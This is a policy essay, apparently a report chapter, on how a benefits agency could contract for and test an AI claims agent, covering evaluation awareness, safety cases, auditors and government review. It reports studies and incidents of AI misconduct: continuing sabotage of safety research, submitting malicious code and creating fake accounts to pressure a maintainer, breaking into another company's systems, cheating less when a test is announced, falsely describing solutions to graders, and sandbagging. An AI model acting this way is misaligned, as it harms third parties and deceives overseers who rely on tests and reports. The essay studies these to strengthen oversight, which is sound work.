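### What a clean test leaves open

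Testers who catch the agent lying once know that it sometimes lies. If they never catch it, it may still lie in situations they didn't try, or it may have lied without their noticing. Their choice of situations can greatly change the result.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tests whether models would sabotage AI safety research. The model works as a research assistant in a simulated AI company, and testers check whether it undermines the work. UK AISI tested several Claude models and found no unprompted sabotage. It then put the models into situations where sabotage had already begun. Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4%, Opus 4.6 3%, and Opus 4.7 never. If a contract set a limit of 5%, whether Mythos Preview passed would therefore depend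 on which of the two tests the contract specified.

A more serious example followed in July 2026, when UK AISI was testing the cyber skills of Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. Testers had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's safeguards for general releases were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The attempt caused no real-world harm. METR investigated a separate incident that month, in which OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into another company's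 systems.

Anthropic's own tests had given some warning. In its June system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic rated the model as more aligned in its behaviour than other developers' models. But it also reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that the model's internal activity indicated it was aware of crossing a line. A buyer who read only the overall rating would have missed the more useful finding. After the incidents, Anthropic raised its assessment of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

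Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the evaluation to test whether the model attacked only because it thought the people were part of the simulation. The model did often reason that its targets were simulated, but it gave invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A contract could adopt the same rule, so that the developer cannot dismiss each instance after the test by saying the model thought the people were simulated.

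Good behaviour is harder to interpret than bad behaviour. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the cause was improved training or the models' awareness that they were being tested.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 12 models, using 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the conversation seemed to serve a real need. The more answers pointed to a test, the higher the transcript's score.

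The result for each model is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect recognition would give 1. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model was the best at telling test transcripts from real ones.

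These figures show how well models can recognize a test when asked to. A model working on a task may not consider whether it is being tested, so Li and colleagues treat the figures as an upper bound, provided that the models answered honestly. They also found that every model they used as a judge rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use, so the source of the real transcripts can bias a comparison. The disability agency should therefore use the agent's own work. After the office trial, the agency could show the agent a mixture of test claims and live claims and ask which are which. A result near 0.5 would be mildly reassuring, while 0.9 would mean that some feature distinguishes the test claims, perhaps old dates or missing caseworker replies.

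Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 includes a measurement of whether models act on their awareness of being tested. The LessWrong writer cheema (2026) examines it in detail in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of automated tests, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice by the model. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

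In the post, cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. A model that suspects a test may take more care than usual, which makes it look better than it is, or less care because it thinks nobody can get hurt, which makes it look worse. A buyer who knows only the 43% cannot correct for either effect.

Reading a model's written reasoning only partly helps detect whether the model knows it is being tested. In June, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested, but that Mythos 5 did not always say so when it knew. An examiner who searched the disability agent's reasoning for the word "test" would find only some of the cases in which the agent was aware of being tested.

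Another LessWrong post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), measures the effect directly by giving models a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. In some runs, the instructions began with an extra line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%.

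This experiment was a few days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds more widely, a test that Fable 5.2 recognised would reveal only about a fifth of its cheating. The effect also appeared between two versions of the same product, so a buyer cannot assume that a test which worked on one version will work on the next. The experiment also showed how a human judge can be misled. Fable 5.2 rarely cheated on most of peralice's other tasks, and its explanations were so plausible that peralice thought the graders had wrongly flagged it, until a closer look showed that it had described its solutions falsely.

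The disability agency could run the same comparison cheaply by giving the agent one set of claims twice, once with a line announcing a test, and comparing how often it closes a claim without opening the medical file. A large gap would count against the agent even if both rates were low. Finding no gap would count less strongly in its favour, because the agent might have recognised the test even without the line.

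### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is a particular problem for tests of dangerous capabilities because an agent can benefit from a low score. If the disability agency removes network access from any agent that can exploit flaws in its software, an agent that wants to keep that access has a reason to fail the hacking test. Reliability tests don't create this incentive because the agent has to do well to pass.

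Van der Weij and colleagues, whose work Li and colleagues cite, showed that language models can underperform strategically on evaluations. This does not show that a commercial model does so of its own accord, but it makes a low score weaker evidence. The score can mean that the model lacks the skill, that the testers did not draw it out, or that the model underperformed strategically. The same problem affects measurements of evaluation awareness, because a model could answer as if it did not recognise a test. Li and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested whether models answer these questions honestly.

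The agency can look for inconsistencies. If the agent fails to find a flaw in the hacking test but repairs a similar one when a caseworker asks for help with a spreadsheet tool, its test score is not credible. It is also suspicious if the agent fails easy questions but answers hard ones correctly. Neither check catches an agent that holds back consistently. If a skill would be very dangerous in this job, the agency does better to assume the agent has it and limit the agent's access accordingly, whatever the score.

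### Safety cases

Engineers have long written safety cases, or structured arguments for a system's safety, for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, divide one into claims, arguments and evidence. A useful case also needs a challenge, meaning the best reason to doubt the argument. For the disability agent, one branch might look like this:

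- Claim: the agent does not use medical records from outside the claim it is deciding.
- Argument: the agent can reach those records only through a system that logs every access, so a complete log without such an access supports the claim.
- Evidence: the logs from the 2,000 claims in the office trial, and a test showing that the logging system records attempts by a person.
- Challenge: the agent could get the same information by asking a caseworker to paste it into a message, which the log would not record.

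The developer now has to answer the challenge, perhaps by searching the messages as well. A single failure rate would not have exposed this gap. The safety case can still include numerical limits, but the developer also has to explain why a given number supports the claim.

Lee and colleagues give several reasons why these arguments are harder to make for AI than for older machines. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, so they cannot list every hazard beforehand. Some tasks have no agreed right answer. The company that supplies the underlying model may also change it without telling the system's owner. Lee and colleagues therefore want developers to update the case with each version and to show that the new version is no less safe than the last.

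Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is the closest thing to a public safety case for alignment. Its section on misalignment makes eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe misalignment throughout a model, unknown to the company, is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports the second claim with its experience of earlier models, its training methods and its alignment tests. Anthropic also lists limitations, including the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than it believes.

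That limitation could affect several branches of the argument. If two tests fail because the model recognises them as tests, the second adds almost no evidence, just as a second agent adds little protection if it repeats the first one's errors. An examiner should therefore ask which single mistake would undermine the most evidence.

Even a detailed safety case ends in a judgement, though it at least gives outsiders something specific to disagree with. In its September system card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic relied on the August report to conclude that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment remained low. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2, but describes such assessments as "ultimately" a matter of "vibes", in which the company gathers a lot of data and then decides how it feels about it. He adds that most of the resulting decisions are good.

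### A pilot in government purchasing

Lee and colleagues tried their method on a pilot system for evaluating tenders, the bids that companies submit for government contracts. Normally two people score each tender independently and then settle their differences. In the pilot, the AI model GPT-4o replaced one of them. The team gave it the tender and the scoring rules but did not train it on past decisions, because that would have inflated its agreement with human reviewers. No tender has a definitively correct score, so the team compared the new process with the old one.

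The main claim was that a person and the AI together are at least as safe, fair and reliable as two people. To test this, both kinds of pair assessed 200 synthetic tenders. The human pairs were inconsistent 3.0% of the time and the mixed pairs 2.8%. The team had set an upper limit of 5% in advance. Lee and colleagues conclude that the government can safely adopt the system, with continued monitoring.

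The published case gives figures only for inconsistency, so it does not support a claim that also covers safety and fairness. Consistent reviews can still be wrong, since two reviewers who both favour polished prose will agree with each other while treating a small firm unfairly. The tenders were also synthetic, so nobody submitted them to win money, whereas a real bidder might hide instructions to the AI in the text.

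Lee and colleagues define the added risk as the difference between the two processes, but they apply the 5% limit to the mixed pairs' own rate. Mixed pairs that were inconsistent 4.9% of the time would meet that limit, even though their rate would be over 60% higher than the human pairs' rate. The sample is also small, and the observed difference of 0.2 percentage points amounts to less than half a tender in 200. Lee and colleagues report 95% confidence that the mixed pairs' rate is below 5%, but the upper confidence bound would be about 5.5% if each tender counted as either consistent or inconsistent. They may have used a finer measure.

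Readers can easily find these faults because the claim, the argument and the figures are all written out. They could not have found them from a press release saying only that the AI had passed its test.

### The Nimrod review

People who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to stop when they have enough. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has criticised safety cases for encouraging this confirmation bias. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, and all 14 people on board died.

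Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that those involved in the Nimrod's recent safety case had missed the best opportunity to discover the aircraft's dangerous design faults. They had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had been in service for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems, which prepared it, had left about 40% of the hazards open. According to Haddon-Cave, QinetiQ, the independent adviser, did not properly check the work, as it was supposed to.

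An AI developer could make a similar mistake. Years of use without a disaster are evidence, and Anthropic reasonably cites its experience with earlier models. But that experience is weaker evidence about a new model with new abilities, and it can discourage people from looking for faults.

The usual safeguard is for the buyer to appoint a hostile reviewer, whose job is to show that the system is unsafe. The Nimrod had a reviewer too, which shows that independence on paper is not enough. The disability agency could pay the reviewer a fixed fee and give the reviewer and the examiner the evidence at the same time. It could also have someone plant a few errors in the safety case before the review. A reviewer who misses most of them has probably not read it carefully.

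The developer would have to answer each objection in writing, and the reviewer would have to say what evidence would settle it, so that the process doesn't go on forever. Anthropic's August report includes a review by Anthropic's own model, Claude. The review might catch errors in reasoning, but a buyer should not count Claude as a hostile reviewer of an argument about whether Claude is trustworthy.

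### What a contract can enforce today

All of this evidence depends on access, so the contract should first let the agency refuse a Pass if the developer withholds the exact version, its logs or its written reasoning. After that, the kinds of evidence differ in how firmly a contract can attach a consequence to them. From most to least enforceable, they are:

| Evidence | What the disability agency could enforce |
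|---|---|
| Instances of a listed act | Refusal if testers find more than a fixed number |
| Difference in behaviour when the agent learns of a test | Refusal if the gap on the same claims exceeds a fixed size |
| Safety case | Refusal if the developer leaves an objection unanswered; otherwise the examiner's judgement |
| Scores for recognising tests | Disclosure, and a new test if the agent recognises the old one too easily |
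| Readings of the model's internal activity | Disclosure, with access for an outside specialist |
| The developer's overall rating of the risk | Disclosure |

Instances of listed acts come first as evidence because a log can show whether they happened. The agency could add this sentence to paragraph 3 of its sample clause: "In 400 hours of attempts by outside testers, and in 6,000 test claims in which nobody tells the Agent to misbehave, the testers must find no case in which the Agent opens a record outside the claim and omits this from its report." Finding no such case in the 6,000 claims would put the rate below about one in 2,000 for similar claims. The 400 hours of attempts wouldn't establish a rate, but they would make it harder for the agent to pass only because nobody looked for violations.

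Comparing the agent's behavior with and without an announced test ranks second because the method is new and has little published evidence to support it. The agency could run 2,000 claims both ways and allow a gap of up to one percentage point in the share of claims that the agent closes without opening the medical file. If that share is about 2%, chance alone would seldom produce a larger gap.

A safety case covers more than either of these tests, but a court could more easily decide whether the developer answered an objection than whether the answer was convincing. Recognition scores and internal readings help an examiner decide how far to trust the other results, but neither yet has an accepted level at which a system should fail. The developer's overall rating comes last because the developer chooses both the scale and the score. When Anthropic moved its rating from "very low" to "low",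 a buyer could reasonably have asked for an explanation, but both ratings would have met a contract's requirement of "low" risk.

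## Who decides whether a system has passed

Two honest people can read the same safety case and disagree about whether the system is safe enough, so the outcome of a gate can depend on who decides. The sample clause assigns the decision to a senior official from outside the project whom both parties name. The disability agency could instead choose a test office, a government institute, a private auditor or a panel of experts.

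### What an adjudicator needs

A good adjudicator for the disability agent would have:

- Independence: neither the agency nor the developer can reward or punish the decision, and the adjudicator gains nothing from a pass.
- Expertise: the adjudicator can tell strong evidence from weak, and would notice, for example, that most of the test claims came from one clinic.
- Access: the adjudicator can examine the exact version of the agent, its logs and the raw results, and can order more tests.
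- Power to refuse: a refusal stops deployment even if everyone else wants to go ahead.
- A route of appeal: somebody else can correct a mistake, on stated grounds and by a stated date.

It is hard to find an adjudicator who understands a frontier model well and is also independent of its developer. Most people who know such a model well work for the developer, used to, or would like to. An adjudicator who spends years inside a company will understand its systems better, but may find it harder to tell colleagues that their system has not passed.

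An examiner who is independent of the developer may also decide unfairly. Deploying a fit agent would gain the agency $30 million and deploying an unfit one would lose it $70 million, so the agency should deploy once the chance that the agent is fit exceeds 70%. But newspapers would blame the examiner for passing an unfit agent, while hardly anyone would notice if the examiner stopped a fit one. An examiner who therefore counts the loss double will require a chance of 82%, and claimants will wait longer for a system that would probably have helped them.

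### Six candidates

| Candidate | Independence | Expertise and access | Power to refuse | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official on the buyer's project | Weak, because the official wants the project to succeed | Knows the task but seldom the model | Yes | Contract disputes process |
| Developer | None | The best of the six | Yes, over its own product | None for the buyer |
| Separate test office | From the developer, and partly from the project | Good if it has enough staff | Usually only reports | Seldom needed, since it only advises |
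| Government institute | Good, unless the government is the buyer | Good, but developers often choose what to share | Usually none | Usually none |
| Private auditor | Depends on who chooses and pays | Varies widely | Only if the contract grants it | Only if the contract grants it |
| Expert or dispute board | Both parties choose and pay | Depends on the members and the contract | Yes, if the contract sends the decision to it | Arbitration or a court |

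The developer is the weakest candidate, for the same reason that companies' own frameworks are weak gates. A separate office like the Pentagon's test office is much better, but a benefits agency that commissions one system every few years does not have enough work for one.

Dispute boards come from the construction industry. The standard contracts of FIDIC, the international federation of consulting engineers, provide for a board of one or three people. The parties should appoint the board at the start of the project and pay its members in equal shares. The members follow the work, so they already know the project when a dispute arises. They have 84 days to decide, and both sides must obey the decision at once, even if one of them intends to take the matter to arbitration.

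A board for the disability agent might consist of a benefits lawyer, a statistician and a professional tester of AI models. If the agency and the developer pay the board equally, neither can buy a favourable decision. This arrangement gives much less protection if both want to deploy, because the claimants who would suffer from a false pass neither appoint the board nor pay it. An ordinary dispute board would not hear the case, since there would be no dispute. The agency could solve this by having an examiner make every decision and keeping the board for appeals.

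### Who pays the auditor

The best experiment on this question concerns factory pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the regulator required many industrial plants to have a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year trial covering 473 plants. They randomly chose about half the plants for a new system:

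1. The plant could no longer choose its auditor, because the researchers assigned one at random.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of a payment from the plant.
3. Other engineers repeated a random sample of the auditor's measurements, a procedure called back-checking.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if the back-checks showed that their readings were accurate.

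The old system was largely corrupt. Its auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met a limit. Firms that audited plants in both groups reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come simply from using better auditors.

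Plants with the reformed audits also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between plants. The worst polluters made most of the cuts. In 2015 Gujarat made it a general rule to assign auditors randomly.

### How far the result carries over to AI

AI companies are about to set up something close to Gujarat's old system. On September 29, 2026, six of them signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by December 31. Each company will hire its own, and the agreement sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

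Two weeks before the accord, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations asked the Senate to make audits both mandatory and independent. The Gujarat experiment supports the demand for independence, but it did not compare mandatory audits with voluntary ones, because audits were mandatory under both systems.

There are several reasons to be cautious about applying this result to AI. Duflo and colleagues changed several things together, so their trial cannot show how much each change contributed. Random assignment also needs a pool of qualified auditors, and few organisations can yet test a frontier model for scheming. Finally, a smokestack has a true emission level, which a second engineer can measure the following week. The agency can likewise recount wrongly ended payments, but if it has a safety case reviewed again, it only gets another opinion.

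Even for counts, back-checks catch less when errors are rare. The agency's test has 120,000 claims, and reviewers recheck the 6,000 or so in which the agent ended payments. If the agent made 22 errors and a friendly auditor recorded ten of them as correct, the total would fall to the permitted 12. A back-check of 300 of the rechecked decisions, chosen at random, would have about a 40% chance of including at least one of those ten, and a back-check of 1,500 would have about a 94% chance. The larger back-check is five times the work, though, and a 40% risk of losing all future business may be enough to keep most auditors honest.

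Today's private audits also have a more basic problem, which is that auditors see too little of the company. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), even the best outside assessments of AI lack features that are standard in older industries, such as extensive use of non-public information. The paper recommends examining the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. An auditor that the agency picks by lot and pays from a central fund will still miss things if the developer shows it only a finished product.

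The disability agency could adopt most of the Gujarat system in one contract. It would agree with the developer on a list of at least three qualified firms before work begins, choose one by lot after the developer submits the agent, and hold the fee in an account neither side can withdraw from. Another firm on the list would do the back-check.

### The US centre and Executive Order 14409

A government institute can test models without depending on developers for its income. The US has had one since 2023, now usually called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department, and tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Its name may have changed again. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered agencies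 in September 2026 to replace "AI" with "SI", for superintelligence. The next month, Britain's AI Security Institute referred to a US "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", apparently the same body.

CAISI looked like the obvious choice to run the government's review of new models, but it did not get the job. The order that created the review, Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) explains the process:

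1. Several agencies, including the Treasury and the National Security Agency (NSA), set up classified tests to decide which AI models count as "covered frontier models".
2. The NSA has the final say on whether a model counts.
3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". An earlier draft would have allowed up to 90 days.
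4. The government and the developer together choose the trusted partners, who receive the model before its general launch.

The order requires the agencies only to consult CAISI's parent institute. A Commerce Department spokesperson declined to tell reporters why CAISI itself had no role, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

Developers are not legally required to pass the review before releasing a model. The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It does not specify what happens to a developer that refuses to take part, which Arnold & Porter thinks could leave agencies room to create incentives. Even without a licensing law, the government has already made Anthropic withdraw a model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) argues that a formal licensing system would in effect codify what the administration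 already does.

As an adjudicator, the NSA has strong expertise in hacking and no need to please AI companies. But its access depends on their consent, and a developer has no stated route of appeal. The agency is also part of the Defense Department, which buys a lot of AI, so it is not independent of the buyer in military contracts. Even for a civilian buyer, its review supports only limited conclusions, because the tests concern cyber capabilities.

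### Secret and published standards

The government finished its framework for these reviews by August 1, 2026. An official confirmed this two days later but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House showed the framework to selected companies, but not to most smaller and open-source developers. In September, more than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked for it to be published, as Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. No public version appears to have been released since then.

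Some secrecy makes sense. A developer with the exact test questions could train its model to score just under the threshold, and a detailed list of dangerous hacking tasks could help attackers. Classified tests may also draw on real weaknesses in government networks that nobody has fixed yet.

The coalition's main argument for publication is that large companies know what the government expects while everyone else has to guess. Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. In *Federation of American Scientists' Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety (2026)*, Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The order also sets no public criteria for choosing trusted partners, even though early access to a powerful model could be worth a lot of money.

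The government can avoid most of this conflict by disclosing the rule but not the test questions. The disability agency tells its developer what the limit is (12 errors) and who will count them, but keeps the 120,000 claims hidden. The White House could likewise publish who decides, what level of ability matters, how long the review takes and how a developer can object, while keeping the tasks classified. AI companies already publish descriptions of their own cyber thresholds, which suggests a general description does little harm.

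Liu proposes that federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory do the assessment, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they would not depend on the developers they assess. But the centres Liu names depend on Defense Department funding, so they would be more convincing assessors of a civilian agency's system than of a weapon.

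### The British institute and resident examiners

Britain's AI Security Institute has similar expertise and even less formal power. It has tested frontier models for three years and sometimes receives them early. Souly and colleagues, for example, worked with a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. But the institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says it does not want to impose requirements on developers and offers instead to help industry develop standards.

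The institute cannot block a model, which probably helps it get access, since a company takes less risk by showing it one. But its findings change nothing unless someone else acts on them. A buyer can give them effect by contract, for instance by making a Pass depend on the institute's report, if the institute agrees to do the work. A benefits agency should not count on that agreement, because the institute concentrates on severe risks from the most capable models.

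*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned US proposal from November, would give the government much deeper access. Within six months, federal agencies and national laboratories would publish a scale of hazard levels, similar to biosafety levels, with required safeguards for each. Teams of federal examiners would work inside the leading AI companies, with full access to their buildings and models, and check the safeguards while developers were still building each model. The proposal compares these examiners to the staff the Pentagon already stations in weapons factories.

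The proposal would also require independent testing before military and intelligence systems are deployed in high-risk uses. Contractors would have to disclose known risks and the limits of their tests, and could face civil liability if they knowingly concealed something serious. These requirements would greatly improve the evidence available for a contractual gate. However, the proposal does not explicitly give the examiners power to stop a release, so someone would still have to decide what to do about a bad finding.

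Resident examiners can learn things that a visiting auditor would miss. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario*, a fictional account of a similar system, a team notices that an internal evaluation now takes two weeks instead of six and asks why. But examiners who work alongside a company's staff may come to adopt its outlook. Banks have had resident examiners for decades, and a 2009 report that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned from the finance professor David Beim found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks.

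The scenario uses two teams to deal with this. Residents watch how the company behaves, while specialists from a national laboratory test the model on their own equipment, with tests the company has never seen. The specialists test for the same kind of risk at every company, so they have less reason to grow attached to one. This division of labour would work well in a contract too. The disability agency could have one official follow the project and a separate examiner decide on the Pass.

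Three bills before Congress differ on who would evaluate AI systems. Hashim and colleagues explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent verification organisations, so their success would depend partly on whether developers could choose and pay their own verifiers. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it passed.

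### Whether an AI model could adjudicate

An AI adjudicator would be cheap and fast, and it could read every log. It would be most useful for judging complicated safety arguments, where human examiners are scarcest, but the little evidence available on how well AI does this is discouraging.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can recognise good safety research. Experienced researchers compared pairs of proposals, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs on which the researchers felt strongly. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human expert and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing.

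The test is a limited guide to adjudication. It measures agreement with researchers' preferences, and the researchers may be wrong. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* also doubts that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Models might well do better at finding flaws in a safety case, which is a different task from choosing a promising research project.

An AI judge would raise two further problems even if it scored well. First, if the judge and the disability agent come from the same underlying model, they may share the same blind spots, and the judge might treat a scheming agent too leniently. Second, a developer with access to the judge can keep rewriting its safety case and choose the version the judge rates highest. If a judge wrongly approves 2% of bad safety cases and its mistakes are independent, it has about an 87% chance of approving at least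 one of 100 versions of a bad case.

The agency can still use AI models as assistants. One model could search the logs for files that the agent opened without permission, and another could list objections that the developer has not answered. A person can check these findings quickly, but checking a model's overall verdict would take about as long as deciding without it.

### Disputes and the cost of delay

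A developer who loses a $50 million deployment will try to contest the refusal. The sample clause has no procedure for this, so it should state what the developer can challenge.

The developer should be able to challenge the facts behind a failed result. If the agent was marked wrong on 13 claims, a mistake in the official answer to one old claim could account for the failure. The agency can show the developer those 13 claims, with the names removed, because any retry will use different ones. But rechecking only those 13 can never raise the error count, and reviewers may have marked some wrong decisions as correct. Whoever hears the appeal should therefore also recheck a random sample of the decisions marked correct.

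The developer should also be able to object that the examiner broke the agreed procedure, for instance by testing the wrong version. It should not be able to dispute the limit of 12, which it accepted when it signed. Judgements about alignment are harder to handle, because if the appeal body could replace the examiner's view with its own, the developer would get a second chance with a new judge. The appeal body should ask only whether the examiner considered the developer's reply and gave reasons that a competent expert could accept.

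Ordinary courts are slow at deciding whether a system has passed. Under a standard US federal contract, a contractor first gets a decision from the contracting officer. It can then appeal to a board of contract appeals within 90 days, or sue in the Court of Federal Claims within a year. Either route can take longer than the useful life of an AI model. That procedure does not generally cover prototype agreements, so their parties need to write their own dispute procedure.

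Even FIDIC's 84 days would be too long for a developer that updates its model every 60 days. *The Frontier Scenario* suggests a faster schedule, in which evaluators have 30 days to test a model. If they find a problem, the company has seven days to respond with a plan to fix it. If they find nothing in the 30 days, the company may go ahead, because Americans for Responsible Innovation regards a gate without a timetable as an indefinite hold.

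That objection is fair, but if a system passed automatically whenever the examiner missed a deadline, developers would benefit from sending their evidence late or disorganized. The agency could instead pay the developer a fixed sum, say $10,000, for each day that the examiner is late. The examiner would then have a reason to hurry, and no untested agent would go live because somebody was ill.

The agent should stay out of use during the appeal. Over a five-year deployment, a fit agent would gain the agency an average of $500,000 a month, while an unfit one would lose it about $1.2 million a month. After one failed test, the chance that the agent is fit is only about 0.34, so the expected loss from running it during the dispute is about $600,000 a month. If the developer wins, the agency can extend the option by the length of the dispute so that the developer doesn't lose the deal because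 of the delay.

An appeal also gives an unfit agent another chance to pass, so it should cost the developer money, as each test attempt does. If the developer forfeits a $100,000 deposit when an appeal fails, appealing for an unfit agent loses money on average if the appeal body overturns fewer than about 1% of correct refusals.

Appeals by developers can correct only false stops. Nobody who signed the contract has a strong reason to appeal against a false pass, so an appeals process for the developer alone will shift the mistakes towards deploying bad systems. The agency can balance this by giving claimants a voice. The sample clause could end with an eighth paragraph:

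"Within seven days of the Examiner's decision, the Developer may ask the Board to review a refusal, and a claimants' organisation named in this contract may ask it to review a Pass. The Board may overturn the decision if it finds an error of fact, a breach of the test procedure, or reasoning that no competent expert could accept. It will decide within 21 days. The Agent will decide no real claims until the seven days have passed and any review has ended. The Developer will deposit $100,000 with its request, and the Agency will return the deposit if the Board overturns the refusal."

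## Refusals, waivers and changes after the decision

After the adjudicator decides, officials can still waive a test, delay acting on a refusal or install a new, untested version. US agencies have published some evidence of what they do in practice, though much of it is self-reported.

### What happened in 13 purchases

GAO's April 2026 review covered 13 AI purchases at four agencies and the 44 contracts and agreements behind them. By February 2026 the agencies had retired three of the 13 systems. One was the suicide-prevention tool that Veterans Affairs had stopped before production because of its cost. The other two were FEMA's tool for drafting disaster-mitigation plans and another FEMA tool that assessed building damage from aerial images.

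Veterans Affairs saved money by stopping, but it lost much of what it could have learned because officials did not record their lessons, even though the department had several other AI purchases under way for suicide prevention.

FEMA officials found that the damage model struggled to tell types of dwelling apart. They told the vendor but kept no record, and FEMA then decided to use the vendor for another 12 months. GAO gives no reason for the model's later retirement. Renewal is a natural point for a second gate, but whoever decides needs the evidence from the first year. FEMA could also stop using the drafting tool, but its contract gave it no right to require the vendor to test improvements.

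Project Maven added performance requirements after it had started. It also gave several vendors relatively small contracts so that it could test their products before making larger commitments. A buyer that starts without a gate can therefore add one later, as long as it still has money to withhold.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the rest of the government, runs a suite of reliability tests on models for USAi, a platform that offers agencies a choice of chat models, before awarding multi-year contracts. It also tracks results over time, partly to judge whether new versions justify their often much higher prices.

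The Army also rejected a proposal for targeting software because of its price, about $300,000 per combat vehicle per year. Licences for the whole fleet would have cost more than $500 million a year.

GAO chose the 13 purchases for their variety and does not treat them as representative, so they show that these problems occur and how officials responded, but not how common the problems are. GAO describes no case in which an agency stopped a system because it failed a safety test. Even if the 13 purchases were a random sample with no such refusals, the true share could be as high as 21%.

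### Minimum practices for high-impact AI

Civilian agencies must also follow general rules on using AI, whatever their contracts require. These rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), the OMB memo usually cited as M-25-21. The memo presumes that AI is high-impact if it is a principal basis for deciding whether someone stays eligible for benefits, so it would cover the disability agent. It requires seven practices:

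| Minimum practice | What the disability agency would do |
|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Test the agent under conditions like those of real use, and plan for the risks |
| Impact assessment | Compare the agent with the existing process, have an uninvolved employee review the assessment, and get a signature from the person who accepts the risk |
| Monitoring | Look for harm, and for changes in the agent or the claims |
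| Training | Teach caseworkers to interpret the agent's decisions |
| Human oversight | Let caseworkers intervene, with a fail-safe where practicable |
| Appeals | Give claimants a timely review by a person |
| Feedback | Let claimants and caseworkers report problems |

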